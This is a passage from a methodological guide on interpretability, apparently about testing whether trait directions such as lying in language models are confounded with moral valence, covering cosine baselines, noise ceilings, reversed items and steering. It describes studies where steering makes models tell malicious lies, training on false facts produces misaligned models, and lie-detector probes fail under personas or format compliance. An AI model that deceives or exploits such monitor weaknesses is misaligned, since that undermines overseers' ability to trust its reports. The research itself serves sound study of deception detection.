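|---|---|---|
| Moral and immoral acts (Cho and colleagues) | Last | Each layer separately |
| Opinions on statements (Lu, Song and Wang) | Last before the answer | 28 of 48 |
| Choices between tasks (Gilg and colleagues, Gemma) | End of the user's message | 32 of 62 for prediction, 23 for steering |
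| Passages about feelings (Berg and Kaiser) | Average of all | Middle |
| Nine emotion stories (Radwan and colleagues) | Last | Second to last |

The good-versus-bad axis should come from the same layer and token positions as the trait direction it will be compared with. Directions from different layers are hard to compare because the model may represent the same thing differently in each. Token position matters too, because activations at the last token of a prompt reflect what the model is about to write, while an average over a passage reflects more of what the passage contains. If a researcher takes the trait direction from one and the good-versus-bad axis from the other, a low cosine similarity may only reflect that difference.

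Results from a single layer can also be misleading. In Qwen 2.5-7B, scores on the moral and price axes correlated at +0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17. A researcher should choose the layer using the validation texts, before looking at any result for the trait direction, and also report results for the neighboring layers.

For the final validation, people rate a new collection of texts on all four questions, with different people answering each question. The four kinds of valence should vary independently across the collection, since their ratings would be correlated in ordinary texts. Each axis should correlate strongly with its own ratings and only weakly with the other three, and none should correlate with unrelated qualities such as size or temperature. If an axis does not predict its own ratings, a low cosine between it and the trait direction is no evidence that the direction is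 free of that kind of badness.

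## Measuring how far the trait direction lies along the axis

After validating the axes, a researcher can measure how far a trait direction lies along each one. This takes two versions of the trait direction, one from a natural set and one from a crossed set. If the natural version has a high cosine with the moral axis and the crossed version has a low one, most of the badness in the natural version came from the choice of texts. Without the high cosine for the natural version, a low cosine for the crossed version could just mean that the axis doesn't capture the relevant kind of badness.

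### Two versions of one direction

The natural and crossed sets can come from the same scenarios. Suppose a researcher has 100 scenarios, each with a text in all four cells. For the natural set, they take the malicious lie and the kind truth from every scenario. For the crossed set, they take that pair from a random 50 scenarios, and the kind lie and hurtful truth from the other 50. Each set then has 100 lies and 100 truths about the same topics, and the main difference is how often lying and badness go together. The sets should be the same size because a direction computed from fewer texts is noisier, which lowers its cosines.

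The researcher then computes both directions at every layer and takes the cosine of each with all four axes. In Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this gives 224 cosines. A few are bound to look striking, which is another reason to choose the main layer and axis beforehand.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much steering results can depend on the layer. They steered five Qwen 3 models toward concepts such as Paris. When they picked the strength by hand and used a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88% across the models. When they used some of the concepts to choose the layer and strength, then tested the others, the share ranged from 71% to 100%. The best layer was then about four-fifths of the way through every model.

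Each cosine also needs an interval. The four texts of a scenario share characters and wording, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. The researcher can instead draw 100 scenarios at random with replacement, keep all the texts of each, recompute everything, and repeat this about a thousand times. Wu and colleagues similarly resampled whole concepts. The most useful interval is for the drop from the natural to the crossed cosine, which the researcher can compute within each resample. The texts used to compute the axis also need resampling.

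### What counts as a high cosine

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses as its baseline. With 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.017, so a cosine of 0.1 would be six standard deviations above the mean. But activations vary far more along some directions than others. A direction computed from real texts will tend to favor those directions even if its labels are meaningless, so random vectors are too weak a baseline.

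In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of texts, then measured its cosine with meaningless directions of three kinds, 320 of each.

| Meaningless direction | Standard deviation of the cosine | Cosines of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within the eight directions of greatest variation | 0.338 | 7.8% |
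| From the same pairs, with shuffled labels | 0.577 | 25.3% |

For the last kind, a coin toss decided which text in each pair counted as sycophantic. The cosines are so large because the differences within pairs mostly run along the same line, whichever way round one takes them. With dᵢ for the difference within pair i and u for the real direction at length 1, the standard deviation is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

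where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. A was 0.61 here. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't necessarily help. In simulations for 21 combinations of text collection and layer, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

To get a baseline for a good-versus-bad axis, one can substitute the axis for u. In a natural set, every pair differs in malice, so directions from shuffled labels can still point strongly toward good or bad. In a crossed set, the researcher should shuffle the labels "lie" and "truth" separately among the good items and among the bad ones. This makes the labels meaningless while keeping good and bad items balanced under each label. The baseline is the range of cosines between the axis and the directions from these shuffles.

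Rescaling a direction to length 1 also hides how weak it is. With shuffled labels, the two averages nearly coincide, and the short vector between them can point anywhere. Before rescaling, the dot product of the trait direction with the axis is the lies' average score on the axis minus the truths' average score. With shuffled labels, this difference shrinks as the set grows, so it is a better test than the cosine of whether any valence is left. The cosine measures how much of the direction the valence makes up.

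Unrelated traits provide a third baseline. The 240 traits that Lu and colleagues used include some, such as "speculative", that people neither strongly admire nor strongly condemn. If a researcher builds directions for a dozen of these with the same method and number of texts, and their cosines with the moral axis are typically around 0.3, then a cosine of 0.33 for lying needs no explanation specific to lying. Raters should confirm that the comparison traits are neutral, since a trait like "methodical" sounds like praise.

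### Noise and the split-half ceiling

Noise can make a contaminated direction look clean, because any direction computed from a limited number of texts contains some random error, which pulls its cosine with the axis toward 0. To measure the error, researchers split the scenarios into random halves, compute the direction in each half, and take the cosine between the two directions, averaged over many splits.

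Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the result when the direction is a difference of means:

split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of texts on each side, and ρ is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical standard deviation of one dimension within a side. For 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the split-half cosine was between 0.98 and 0.99 at all six layers tested, and the formula was off by less than 0.001. But harmful and harmless requests are very different texts, and a direction for white lies is unlikely to be as stable.

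Crossing makes the noise worse because removing badness brings the two averages closer together. In the earlier example, where badness has twice the effect of lying, crossing cuts the squared distance between them to a fifth. A split-half cosine of 0.95 in the natural set would then fall to about 0.79 in the crossed set, according to Varshney's formula. Noise would therefore cause some of the drop in the cosine with the axis.

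The split-half cosine therefore has to come from the same set, model and layer as the direction being tested. Varshney followed this rule when testing whether compressing a model to 4 bits per weight moves its refusal direction. The directions before and after compression had a cosine of 0.965. Directions computed from two halves of the data in the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so compression had moved the direction by more than noise would explain.

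Charles Spearman published a correction for noise in 1904, and *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) restates it for measurements from trained models. If two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of r with each other, each has a cosine of about √r with the true direction. Even if a trait direction and an axis were truly identical, their measured cosine would reach only √(r₁ × r₂), the split-half ceiling, where r₁ and r₂ are their split-half cosines. Dividing the raw cosine by this ceiling gives the corrected cosine. The table shows an invented example in which every direction comes from half of the scenarios.

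| Invented example | Natural set | Crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine with the moral axis | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Split-half cosine of the trait direction | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Split-half cosine of the axis | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.87 = 0.38 |

Crossing cuts the cosine roughly in half with or without the correction, so noise isn't the main reason for the drop. The share of the direction's squared length that lies along the axis, which is the square of the corrected cosine, falls from 54% to 14%.

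The researcher can use the ratings to check whether the remaining 0.38 needs a special explanation. In the earlier example, a 60/40 split of bad items gave a cosine of 0.37. If badness again has twice the effect of lying, a valence difference between the lies and truths of about a fifth of the gap between good and bad items would explain all of the 0.38. If new raters find a much smaller difference, the rest probably comes from the model or from the meaning of lying.

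The correction has to match the sample size, because directions computed from all the scenarios are less noisy than directions computed from half of them. Dividing the full-sample cosine by a half-sample ceiling therefore overcorrects. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts a split-half cosine r to its full-sample value. It turns 0.80 into 0.89 and 0.95 into 0.97, which raises the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.93.

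When a split-half cosine is close to 0, the correction gives meaningless values. Li and Ni applied it to the correlation between two measures of how hard training images are to learn, in each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. Under their own rule, they correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the confidence intervals, which tends to correct too little. They designed the rule for correlations, but the same caution applies to cosines. Trait directions in early layers may well fail such a test, and for those layers it is better to report the raw cosine and the ceiling without a corrected value.

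Each resample adds noise to that already in the original sample, so resampled cosines tend to be too low, by about 6% for full-sample directions in the invented example. The researcher can allow for this by taking the interval's width from the resamples and centering it on the original estimate. When computing split-half cosines, the researcher must also keep all copies of a scenario in the same half, because otherwise the halves would agree too well.

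The ceiling accounts only for error from having a limited number of texts. If one language model wrote everything in the same style, both halves share that style and agree partly because of it. The ceiling therefore does not account for shifts like those Nghiem and colleagues saw after rewording their prompts. A researcher who has texts from two writers can get a stricter figure by putting one writer's texts in each half.

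### The trait among good items and among bad items

A crossed set averages over kind and malicious lies, and the average can conceal a disagreement between them. To check, one can compute the direction twice, once from the good items (kind lies minus kind truths) and once from the bad items (malicious lies minus hurtful truths). In terms of the four-cell model, these are 2(T − I) and 2(T + I). If they have the same length, their cosine is

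(‖T‖² − ‖I‖²) / (‖T‖² + ‖I‖²)

which is near 1 when the interaction is small, and negative when the interaction is longer than the trait's own effect.

Truth directions can disagree strongly. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in four forms, true and false, with and without a negation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the truth direction from affirmative sentences had a cosine of −0.415 with the one from negated sentences. By the formula above, the interaction is about 1.6 times as long as the shared part. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where it ranked nearly all true sentences below false ones. Yet the average of the two directions had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated sentences. So even strong disagreement doesn't rule out a common direction, and here averaging over the cells was enough to find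 it.

The disagreement also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth at layer 7, and the general direction explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more of it than the reversing direction did. A researcher who looked only at an early layer would wrongly conclude that the model has no general representation of truth.

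Sets of lies can produce the same pattern even when the model does not represent lying. In the party scenario, both kind replies call the book "gripping", which is a lie when Ruth struggled to stay awake, and both hurtful replies call it "slow", which is a lie when she loved it. The lie and the truth in each pair therefore differ only in Ruth's opinion. A model that represented only that opinion would give exactly opposite directions for kind and hurtful lies, with a cosine of −1. Averaging over all four cells cancels the opinion out of the trait direction, but the opinion still confounds the comparison between cells. Mixing in scenarios with other designs helps, as long as no single feature separates ordinary from reversed items in all of them.

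Neuroscientists compare directions from different conditions to judge how abstractly a brain represents something. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied this method to a game whose rules reverse without warning. They measured how consistent the directions were, using a parallelism score, and tested whether a classifier trained in some conditions worked in the others. Training a model on records of the game raised the parallelism score by about 33% and the classifier's performance across conditions by about 13%. Training can therefore affect whether a model has one direction or two.

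Each of the two directions is estimated from only half of the texts, so each needs its own ceiling. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions, one for missed cases and one for false alarms, with the split-half cosine of each. It also scores new patients with the difference between the two directions. If both were estimates of the same direction, the difference would be mostly noise, and the AUROC on new patients would be near 0.5. For lying, the difference is the interaction, and one can test whether it separates ordinary from reversed items in new scenarios.

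For at least one behavior, the trait directions computed from good items and from bad items nearly agree. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) found a cosine between the benign and harmful versions of 0.72 in one model, where the ceiling was 0.82 to 0.88, and 0.970 in another, where the ceiling was 0.985. When the two directions disagree, a single cosine with the good-versus-bad axis hides the difference between them, so the researcher should report that cosine separately for good and bad items.

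### Giving more weight to dimensions that vary

The ordinary cosine doesn't adjust for how much activations vary in each dimension, so a few dimensions with extreme values can dominate it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions drive the variation in cosine similarity between words in the later layers of several older models. In one layer of BERT, removing one dimension changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. Subtracting two averages removes any constant offset, so this problem should affect trait directions less than single activations. It is still worth recomputing the cosine without the few largest dimensions, since a large change would suggest that they dominate it.

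Thousands of dimensions that barely vary cause a different problem, because they add noise to the cosine and hardly affect how a direction scores any text. The Mahalanobis cosine gives them little weight. For directions a and b it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations for some collection of texts, which records how much they vary along each direction. Put more simply, it is the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to those texts.

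In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this measure predicts whether a probe will work on a new kind of text. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two kinds of lying. In the first kind, sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the user's expectation. They also used tests from earlier research, such as one about insider trading.

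Across all pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near 0 for most pairs, whether or not the probe transferred. For instance, a probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, while a probe for sycophantic lying had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truth.

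Probes for the five kinds of truth worked on one another's texts but almost entirely failed on the two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so, as with negation, poor transfer between two directions didn't mean the model lacked a common one. When probes for the kinds of truth other than ethical truth were tested on sycophantic lies, their AUROC was lower after assistant training, falling from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen models, this drop appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

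*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to two smaller models and to 24 datasets, including some on gender and on general language tasks. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The paper also includes a proof of why the relation between the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC is nearly linear. When the two classes are balanced and far apart, a Mahalanobis cosine of m gives an AUROC of roughly 0.5 + 0.56m, so 0.33 corresponds to about 0.69. This formula converts the lie direction's cosine with the good-versus-bad axis into an estimate of how well that direction would sort good texts from bad ones, which is easier to interpret.

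The result holds for trained classifiers, but the share of variation explained fell from 98% to 79% with difference-of-means directions, which most trait studies use. Researchers who want to rely on the straight line should therefore train a classifier for the good-versus-bad axis, using balanced classes. The method also needs labeled texts from the target domain, and anyone who has those can compute the AUROC directly.

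For contrast sets, the most important choice is which texts to estimate Σ from. In the earlier example, T and V have lengths of 1 and 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the ordinary cosine is 0 because T and V are at right angles. With Σ from a natural set, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.63, because lies and badness coincide in those texts and so the two directions' scores rise and fall together. With Σ from a crossed set, it is 0. Estimating Σ from the natural set would therefore bring back the confound that crossing removed.

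### Which character the model is playing

All these measurements apply to a model in a particular role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while prompting the model to play various personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the changes were consistent across traits. How well probes worked and what steering did also varied with these changes.

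Good-versus-bad axes can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained classifiers for factual and for ethical answers in Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with no preceding conversation. After a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day", both directions reversed, and unethical answers scored as more ethical than ethical ones. Including opposite-day examples in training made the factuality direction more robust. But it still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic after a scripted dialogue in which an AI discussed its consciousness, though basic science facts mostly kept their scores. A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

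If the natural set's lies come from prompts that tell the model to be malicious, and the crossed set comes from a default assistant, the change of role could explain the drop in the cosine. The researcher can keep the role the same across both sets, then repeat the comparison in two or three other roles to see how far the result extends. A new role may rotate the trait direction and the axis together, leaving their cosine unchanged, so the researcher should also compare each with the version measured in the default role.

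### Reading the result

Trait directions may tilt toward good or bad because of the stimuli, the model's training, or the meaning of the trait, and the comparison can help decide between these explanations. Crossing changes only the stimuli. To separate the other two, the researcher can repeat the measurement in a base model, where the tilt should weaken only if it came from assistant training.

A cosine near 0 counts as "vanished" only if its interval excludes every value large enough to matter in practice. Varshney makes the same point about compressed models, where failing to detect that a direction moved doesn't show that it stayed in place. The researcher has to choose in advance the smallest cosine that would matter, for example 0.1. The table assumes corrected cosines and ratings from people who did not help select the items.

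| Natural set | Crossed set | Explanations left standing | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Vanishes | The stimuli | Whether the result holds for the other axes and nearby layers |
| High | Shrinks, and residual valence could account for the rest | The stimuli, including imbalance that crossing didn't remove | Whether the rest disappears with better-matched items |
| High | Shrinks, but residual valence is too small to account for the rest | The stimuli, plus the model's training or the trait's meaning | Whether the rest is weaker in a base model |
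| High | Stays | The model's training or the trait's meaning, or a crossing that the model didn't register | Whether activations distinguish kind lies from malicious ones |
| High | Reverses | The stimuli, with a crossing that went too far | Whether new raters find the lies better than the truths |
| Low | Low | No link between the trait and this kind of valence, or a poor measurement | The ceiling, and whether the axis predicts its own ratings |

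## Testing the direction on reversed items and by steering

A cosine describes only where a trait direction points. Reversed items test how the direction ranks texts, and steering tests how a model's output changes when a researcher adds the direction to its activations.

### Kind lies against hurtful truths

For lying, the researcher builds the direction from a natural set of malicious lies and kind truths. They then use it to score kind lies and hurtful truths from new scenarios, and compute the AUROC with lies as the positive items. A value near 1 means the direction follows lying. A value near 0 means it follows badness, because the hurtful truths score higher. A value near 0.5 means either that lying and badness raise the scores about equally or that the scores have little to do with either.

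Suppose, as in earlier examples, that lying and badness shift the activation at right angles, by lengths a and b, and that noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For a difference of means from a natural set, the AUROC on reversed items is

Φ((a² − b²) / √(2(a² + b²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For ordinary items, the minus sign becomes a plus.

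| Effect of lying (a) | Effect of badness (b) | AUROC, ordinary items | AUROC, reversed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

All three directions perform equally well on ordinary items, where lying and badness always coincide, so only the reversed items can distinguish the directions.

The researcher should run the same test on the direction from the crossed set. In the last row, removing badness from the direction would raise the AUROC on reversed items from 0.17 to 0.76. It would also lower the AUROC on ordinary items from 0.94 to 0.76, because badness helped identify the malicious lies, so a drop on ordinary items is not evidence that the crossing failed.

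An AUROC near 0.5 can mean that the direction is mixed or that it is uninformative. Testing the direction on new ordinary items shows which, because only a mixed direction still separates those items. Computing the AUROC for each type of scenario is also useful, since the average can hide opposite results, such as an AUROC near 1 for scenarios about novels and near 0 for scenarios about money. With only 25 kind lies and 25 hurtful truths, the AUROC typically varies by about 0.08 by chance.

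Even extreme AUROC values can mislead if the scenarios share a flaw. In the two-occasion version of Ruth and Daniel's scenario, every lie is praise, so a direction that tracked only praise would get an AUROC of 1. In the party version, the blunt truth is criticism and the kind lie is praise, so a direction that tracked only criticism would get 0. Running the test in both versions exposes the problem because the results contradict each other.

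A direction that tracks improbable text, a confound discussed earlier, could also appear to track badness, because a model may assign a lower probability to blunt criticism of a dull book than to polite praise for it.

### Stress tests for lie detectors

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the best-developed use of this logic, although the researchers reversed confounds other than badness. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers reviewed all 8,916 responses by hand.

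They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, since the user receives the same falsehood whatever the reason. This definition is broader than the one used for contrast sets, which treats a sincere flat-earther as mistaken rather than lying.

When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones. But only the false answers came with a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona prompt. They then built three more sets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

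- **Likelihood (200 answers).** A quiz awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in every pair.
- **Persona belief (200 answers).** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether her answer will reflect this.
- **Compliance (400 answers).** The prompt requires a particular kind of bracket, and only the wrong answer uses it. For 7 + 6, the choice might be a 13 in round brackets or an 11 in the square ones requested.

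The table shows the AUROC for four of the nine earlier probes and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means the probe rates every true answer as more honest than every false one.

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
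| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with conflicting examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On compliance, eight of the nine earlier probes fell below 0.5, so they mostly rated a wrong answer in the right format as more honest than a right answer in the wrong format. The ninth scored 0.956, but only 0.196 with the original prompts. It probably pointed the wrong way in general, which happened to help here.

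The new probe was trained on simple facts and on questions for which the prompt requires the wrong answer. For instance, the model is told to always answer "No" and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, and "Yes" counts as honest. Since these conflicts make up a third of the data, the probe's perfect scores on the three sets are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 with a shared persona prompt is more impressive, because the training data contained no personas.

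This probe and the first one in the table can use the same facts about cities and Spanish words. Adding conflicting examples on those two topics raised the score for compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score with a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. Reversed items in a training set can therefore change what a probe measures, even when the topics stay the same.

A probe can pass all three tests and still be unsound. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each of them and 1.000 with the original prompts, but 0.171 with a shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, so that when playing a flat-earther it would call the claim that the Earth is round a lie. The test with Nora might miss this because its prompt only describes her belief, while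 "You are a staunch flat-earther" tells the model to adopt one.

The low score doesn't seem to come from inserting answers that the model wouldn't have written after that prompt. When the researchers put both answers after Llama's ordinary assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the persona prompt.

None of these sets reverses moral valence. A wrong sum in the required brackets harms nobody, and Nora's belief is neither kind nor cruel. Compliance is related to what developers approve of in an assistant, but following a rule about brackets is a tiny part of that. A probe could pass every test in the table and still score a cruel truth as less honest than a white lie. To test for this, a researcher could put kind lies and hurtful truths after the same prompt, roughly matching the two groups on probability and on compliance with any instructions.

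An earlier lie detector for Mistral 7B had already shown that such a probe can pick up much more than its target. The detector was built from activations for true and false statements, and it was good at recognizing lies the model was asked to tell. But it also responded to short stories, correct computer code and simple reasoning, and it responded more strongly to code that printed "do as i say" than to code that printed "hello world". It may have been detecting any output other than a familiar fact.

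Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honest text stopped the false alarms for fiction but not for code and reasoning, so each kind of harmless text may need its own examples. The fix also required a trained classifier. A difference of means couldn't separate lies from both facts and fiction, presumably because fiction differs from lies in many other ways.

### When framing passes for a trait

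An instruction can leave traces in a text that resemble a trait. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had this problem when they trained Qwen3.6-27B on false facts, such as the claim that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. They collected the training answers with two kinds of prompt. One told the model to base its answers on the false claim and never acknowledge that it was false, and the other described a world in which the claim was true. They removed the prompts before training, so the model was trained only on the questions and answers.

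For 11 of 12 facts, models trained on the answers from the first prompt gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even though the training texts contained nothing overtly harmful.

The researchers tested whether they could spot the riskier texts before training. For seven facts, they ran both sets of texts through the untrained model and scored them with eight persona vectors, including evil, dishonesty and sycophancy. Only sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact, with the riskier texts scoring 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations higher. On some facts, the riskier texts scored lower for evil and callousness.

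The first prompt told the model to assert a claim and never qualify it, which is a compliant stance in itself. The sycophancy vector may have responded to traces of that stance in the answers, so its response doesn't establish that the riskier texts are sycophantic or that sycophancy causes the misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations, and they don't expect the same signal in texts written another way.

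Their main analysis gives some support to the framing explanation. It subtracts the scores of texts about the true fact, written in the same style, from the scores of each false set. The two false sets then had similar scores on every trait, as expected if style had caused the difference. This evidence is limited because the sets could still differ slightly even though their intervals overlap.

The remedy is the same as for the friendly and expert prompts discussed earlier. In a contrast set for sycophancy, equal numbers of corrections and yielding replies should come from prompts that forbid hedging.

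### Two outcomes to measure when steering

A direction that mixes lying with badness can pass a test that only counts lies, so the researcher has to measure lying and kindness separately, with two tasks.

In the first task, the model can lie or tell the truth. In half of the prompts, the lie is kind, as when Ruth found Daniel's novel dull and he is about to read from it at a party. In the other half, the lie is hurtful, as when she loved the novel but envies him. Steering with a direction for lying should make both kinds of lie more common. Steering with a direction for badness should make the model tell the blunt truth more often when lying would be kind, and lie more often when lying would be hurtful.

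The second task holds honesty fixed. The model has to convey a true message in its own words, for instance that the middle chapters are slow, and raters judge how kindly it does so. Other raters check that the message is still true. If the direction represents only lying, steering along it shouldn't change the kindness ratings.

Rating only the replies from the first task that stayed honest can't replace the second task, because steering will have turned some honest replies into lies. The honest replies that remain may come from scenarios in which the truth was unusually kind or cruel, so their average kindness could change even if the direction had no effect on kindness.

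| What the direction contains | Kind lies | Hurtful lies | Kindness of true messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | More | More | No change |
| Badness | Fewer | More | Falls |
| Both | Depends on the proportions | More | Falls |

The prompts need to leave room for the rate of lying to change, which the two deception scenarios in the Dark Triad study by Berg and Lulla did not. Prompts that produce each kind of lie in roughly 30 to 70% of replies are more sensitive. Including both kinds matters for the same reason that Buchan had to test agreement with facts as well as sycophantic agreement.

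It also helps to steer along the good-versus-bad axis itself, because if that doesn't change the kindness ratings, the test isn't sensitive enough to find badness in the trait direction. A change in those ratings isn't enough to show that the axis is specific to kindness, since reversing the moral component also changed the grammar and price ratings that Cho and colleagues collected.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues came close to this design in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025). In Llama-3.1-8B, they built one direction from requests for lies and requests for the truth, and another from requests for malicious lies and requests for white lies. In one example, the prompt told the model to be a malicious liar and described a cake that was slightly burnt and tasted bad. Steering toward white lies made the model call the cake "divine". When they also steered toward honesty, the model praised the cake but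 conceded that it was "a bit golden brown". Steering toward both malice and honesty made the model insult the baker. Honesty and kindness seem to change separately here, but this is a single example.

The researchers also measured how often the model told the kind of lie that the prompt requested, using 100 test items for each kind.

| Requested lie | No steering | Steered toward it | Steered away from it |
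|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 44% | 9% |
| Malicious | 56% | 71% | 5% |

These figures show that steering can change which kind of lie a model tells. They don't show whether a general direction for lying produces both kinds, because the direction here contrasts malicious lies with white ones. The table also counts only the requested kind of lie, so the malicious lies could have been replaced by white lies, truths or nonsense.

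### Ratings, doses and coherence

Testing only one steering strength can be misleading, because steering may do nothing if it is too weak and may ruin the text if it is too strong. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) use a good procedure in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They first found the range of strengths at which the text didn't degenerate. They then steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each, using five strengths within that range and generating four replies to every prompt at each strength. A separate model rated each reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors in the study.

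For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings against steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts. In the test for lying, this would give one slope for lies and another for kindness. A kindness slope near zero is convincing only if the slope for lies is clearly positive over the same range of strengths.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so the cosines in the previous section can predict them only partly, and steering along a direction at right angles to the moral axis could still make a model less kind.

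Side effects also depended on which behavior the researchers steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two directions can't predict both results because it is the same in either order. So even if steering toward lying makes a model less kind, steering toward cruelty may not make it lie more.

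Most of the side effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. Raters may find a terse reply unkind, so a fall in kindness could come from a change in style rather than from badness in the direction. A researcher can check this by comparing the kindness of replies of similar length, although Ong and colleagues found that length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects they measured.

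Coherence needs its own rating because a broken reply can look like a change in behavior. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 with a prompt for the same behavior. A general test of ability isn't enough. Huan and colleagues found that steering toward honesty lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 61.3% to 59.7%, but a model can choose the right letter and still write incoherent prose.

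*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) combined several of these checks on Llama-3.1-70B. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication, omission and coherence. Luikham labeled 120 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on fabrication in 85% of them and on omission in 82%. The judge sometimes counted a reply as an omission because it left out details the user didn't need. Steering strengths above 1.0 made the text less coherent, so the main results use 1.0.

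Luikham then took scenarios in which the model had fabricated something without instructions to lie, and steered it away from fabrication. A direction from instructed lies made 97% of the replies honest, and one from spontaneous lies made 86% honest. Random directions of the same strength made an average of 35% honest, so the whole effect should not be credited to the lie directions. Some of the change under random steering may be regression to the mean, since Luikham had selected replies with high scores for fabrication. The percentages are also imprecise because few scenarios produced a fabrication.

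As with cosines, random directions are a weak control on their own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for a task with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the task's own direction had a normalized effect of 0.824, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, three directions with other meanings had larger effects (0.612 to 0.665) than the task's own direction (0.544), which a comparison with only a random direction (0.175) would have missed. It is therefore useful to steer with the unrelated-trait directions from the cosine baseline as well, scaled to the same length as the lie direction.

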